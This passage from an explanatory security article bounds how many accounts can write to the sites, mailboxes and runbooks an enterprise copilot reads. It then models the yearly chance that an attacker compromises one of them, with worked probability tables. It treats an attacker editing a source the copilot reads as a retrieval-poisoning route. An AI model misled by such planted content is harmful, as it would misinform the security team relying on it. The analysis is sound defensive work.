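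Many machine identities have nothing to do with documents. A certificate may only prove that a website is genuine, and a cloud role may only let a program start a server. But a single identity, such as a backup product's, may be able to overwrite every file. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the survey's participants couldn't consistently limit service accounts to the access they needed. This suggests that more programs can write than need to, but it doesn't show how many.

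### Bounds for each type of source

Without a measured average, a company can still roughly bound the number of writers from how each source works. The table does this for a company with 4,000 staff, counting only people, not programs.

| Source | Likely number of writers | Why | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private upload | 1 | Only the analyst can add the file | Everyone who edited the original before the upload |
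| Restricted site | Tens, sometimes more than 100 | The team, other groups with access, administrators and people who control accounts | A large nested group or an old sharing link |
| Public team site | At least 4,000 | All staff can edit by default | Guests and outside suppliers |
| Open ticket mailbox or community feed | No limit | Anyone can send a message or join | Nothing |

The estimate for a restricted site is the least certain. A team of 12 is a reasonable minimum if nobody else can edit. Varonis's average of four groups with 15 members each gives about 60 writers, and administrators and people who can reset passwords add to that. The invented runbook from earlier had 92 human editors, which is plausible, but no measurement shows that it is typical.

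One setting can move a site from one row of the table to another. Dartmouth's *SharePoint and m365 Permission Update* announced that the university would remove "Everyone except external users" from all existing SharePoint sites and leave it off new ones. If that group could edit a site, the change would reduce the set of writers from all staff to those who had access some other way. Dartmouth gave data security as the main reason and offered to restore access if the change disrupted a team's work.

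According to Microsoft's *Monitor 'Everyone except external users' (EEEU) sharing with the EEEU activity report*, administrators can also list the sites where somebody has shared content with the whole organisation in the past 28 days. This would help a security team notice a newly opened runbook site, although someone would still have to check whether the whole organisation could edit it.

If a copilot reads even one mailbox that accepts email from anyone, the number of people who can write to its sources is unlimited, so a separate count for each source is more useful than a total.

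### What size means for risk

More writers mean more accounts that an attacker could take over to change a source. Suppose each of *n* accounts has the same chance *p* of being compromised in a year, and one compromise doesn't affect the chance of another. A single account stays safe with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them stay safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

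1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Finding *p* is the hard part. Palo Alto Networks reports that nine out of ten organisations had a successful identity-related breach in the previous 12 months, but that is a rate per organisation, not per account. Verizon's 2026 breach report, as Security Point Break summarises it, found that attackers first got in with stolen credentials in 13 percent of breaches, which isn't a rate per account either.

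One can work backwards from the nine in ten, but only by assuming a number of accounts. If a typical organisation had 4,000, and compromises were independent, then

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9, so *p* ≈ 0.058 percent a year.

This is an illustration rather than a measured rate. Attackers can also get in through machine identities. If the 4,000 accounts were people and each had 109 machine identities, there would be about 440,000 identities, and the same calculation would give a *p* of about 0.0005 percent. The survey also relies on reports from leaders, who may define an identity-related breach differently.

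The table therefore uses several values of *p*. Each cell gives the chance that an attacker compromises at least one writer's account within a year.

| Chance per account, *p* | 12 writers | 400 writers | 4,000 writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 0.12 percent | 3.9 percent | 33 percent |
| 0.058 percent | 0.7 percent | 21 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1.2 percent | 33 percent | 98 percent |
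| 1 percent | 11 percent | 98 percent | Almost 100 percent |

When *n* × *p* is small, the chance of at least one compromise rises almost in proportion to the number of writers. As *n* × *p* grows, the chance levels off because it can't exceed 100 percent. At a *p* of 1 percent, cutting the writers from 4,000 to 400 hardly changes this chance. But it cuts the expected number of compromised accounts from 40 a year to four, so attackers still have far fewer opportunities.

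A company can also use the formula to work out how many writers to allow. The yearly chance stays below 5 percent if a source has at most 512 writers when *p* is 0.01 percent, 88 when it is 0.058 percent, and five when it is 1 percent. These numbers depend so heavily on *p* that a company shouldn't treat any of them as a safe limit.

A compromised account also doesn't mean a changed document. Most intruders probably have other aims, such as stealing data or demanding a ransom. If *q* is the chance that an intruder with a writer's account changes something the copilot reads, the formula becomes

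1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ.

With 4,000 writers, a *p* of 0.058 percent and a *q* of 1 percent, the yearly chance falls from 90 percent to about 2.3 percent. The 1 percent is an assumption, and *q* could rise if attackers learn that editing a wiki page is an easy way to mislead a company's security team. The calculation also leaves out dishonest employees and honest mistakes, neither of which requires a stolen account.

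### Why accounts don't fail independently

Attackers often take over many accounts at once, but the formula treats each account's compromise as independent. The thieves who stole Drift's tokens could reach data at hundreds of organisations through one supplier. Within a company, one stolen password store or one compromised administrator can expose a whole team's accounts.

Dunagan and colleagues estimated how quickly an attacker could spread from one computer to others by using the accounts of people who logged in. They picked 100 starting computers at random and assumed, in the defenders' favour, that the attacker could steal a user's access only at the moment of login. Even so, half of the starting points let the attacker reach more than 700 other machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

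Suppose the 4,000 accounts can only be compromised in batches of 40, for example because each batch shares an administrator. There are then only 100 independent chances of a compromise. If *p* stays at 0.058 percent, the chance of at least one compromise falls from 90 percent to 5.6 percent, but each success gives the attacker 40 accounts.

However, the 0.058 percent figure depends on the assumption that accounts are compromised independently. If they are compromised in batches and nine in ten organisations still have a breach each year, *p* must be about 2.3 percent. A team of 12 in a single batch would then have a 2.3 percent chance of losing all its accounts together, more than three times the 0.7 percent chance of losing at least one under independence. Even with the same survey figure, the estimated risk to a small team therefore depends on how compromises spread.

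Shared causes also limit what a company can achieve by removing writers. Let *c* be the yearly chance of an event that exposes every account, such as an attacker taking over the company directory. If other compromises are independent, the total chance is

1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *c* is 2 percent, the total can't fall below 2 percent, however few writers remain. With 12 writers and a *p* of 0.058 percent, the total is about 2.7 percent, mostly from the shared event. The company would then gain more from protecting its directory than from removing two more editors.

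Some accounts are also at greater risk than others. In 2022, Varonis found that the average company had 4,468 user accounts without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and that 18 of its 33 administrator accounts lacked it too. Varonis quotes Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, as saying that this protection makes people 99 percent less likely to get hacked. If that is even roughly right, two accounts that can write to the same source could differ a hundredfold in their risk of being hacked.

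Unused accounts are a particular worry because their owners won't notice strange activity. Varonis's 2025 report found that 88 percent of organisations had accounts that were still enabled but no longer used, with an average of 15,000 per organisation. Some very large organisations probably raise that average, so a typical company may have far fewer.

If account *i* has its own chance *p*ᵢ, the formula becomes

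1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose 12 analysts log in with security keys and each has a yearly risk of 0.01 percent, for a combined risk of 0.12 percent. Adding one old service account with a risk of 2 percent raises the total to 2.1 percent, the same increase as adding 202 more analysts with security keys. A team with such an account on its list should deal with it before debating which analysts need to edit.
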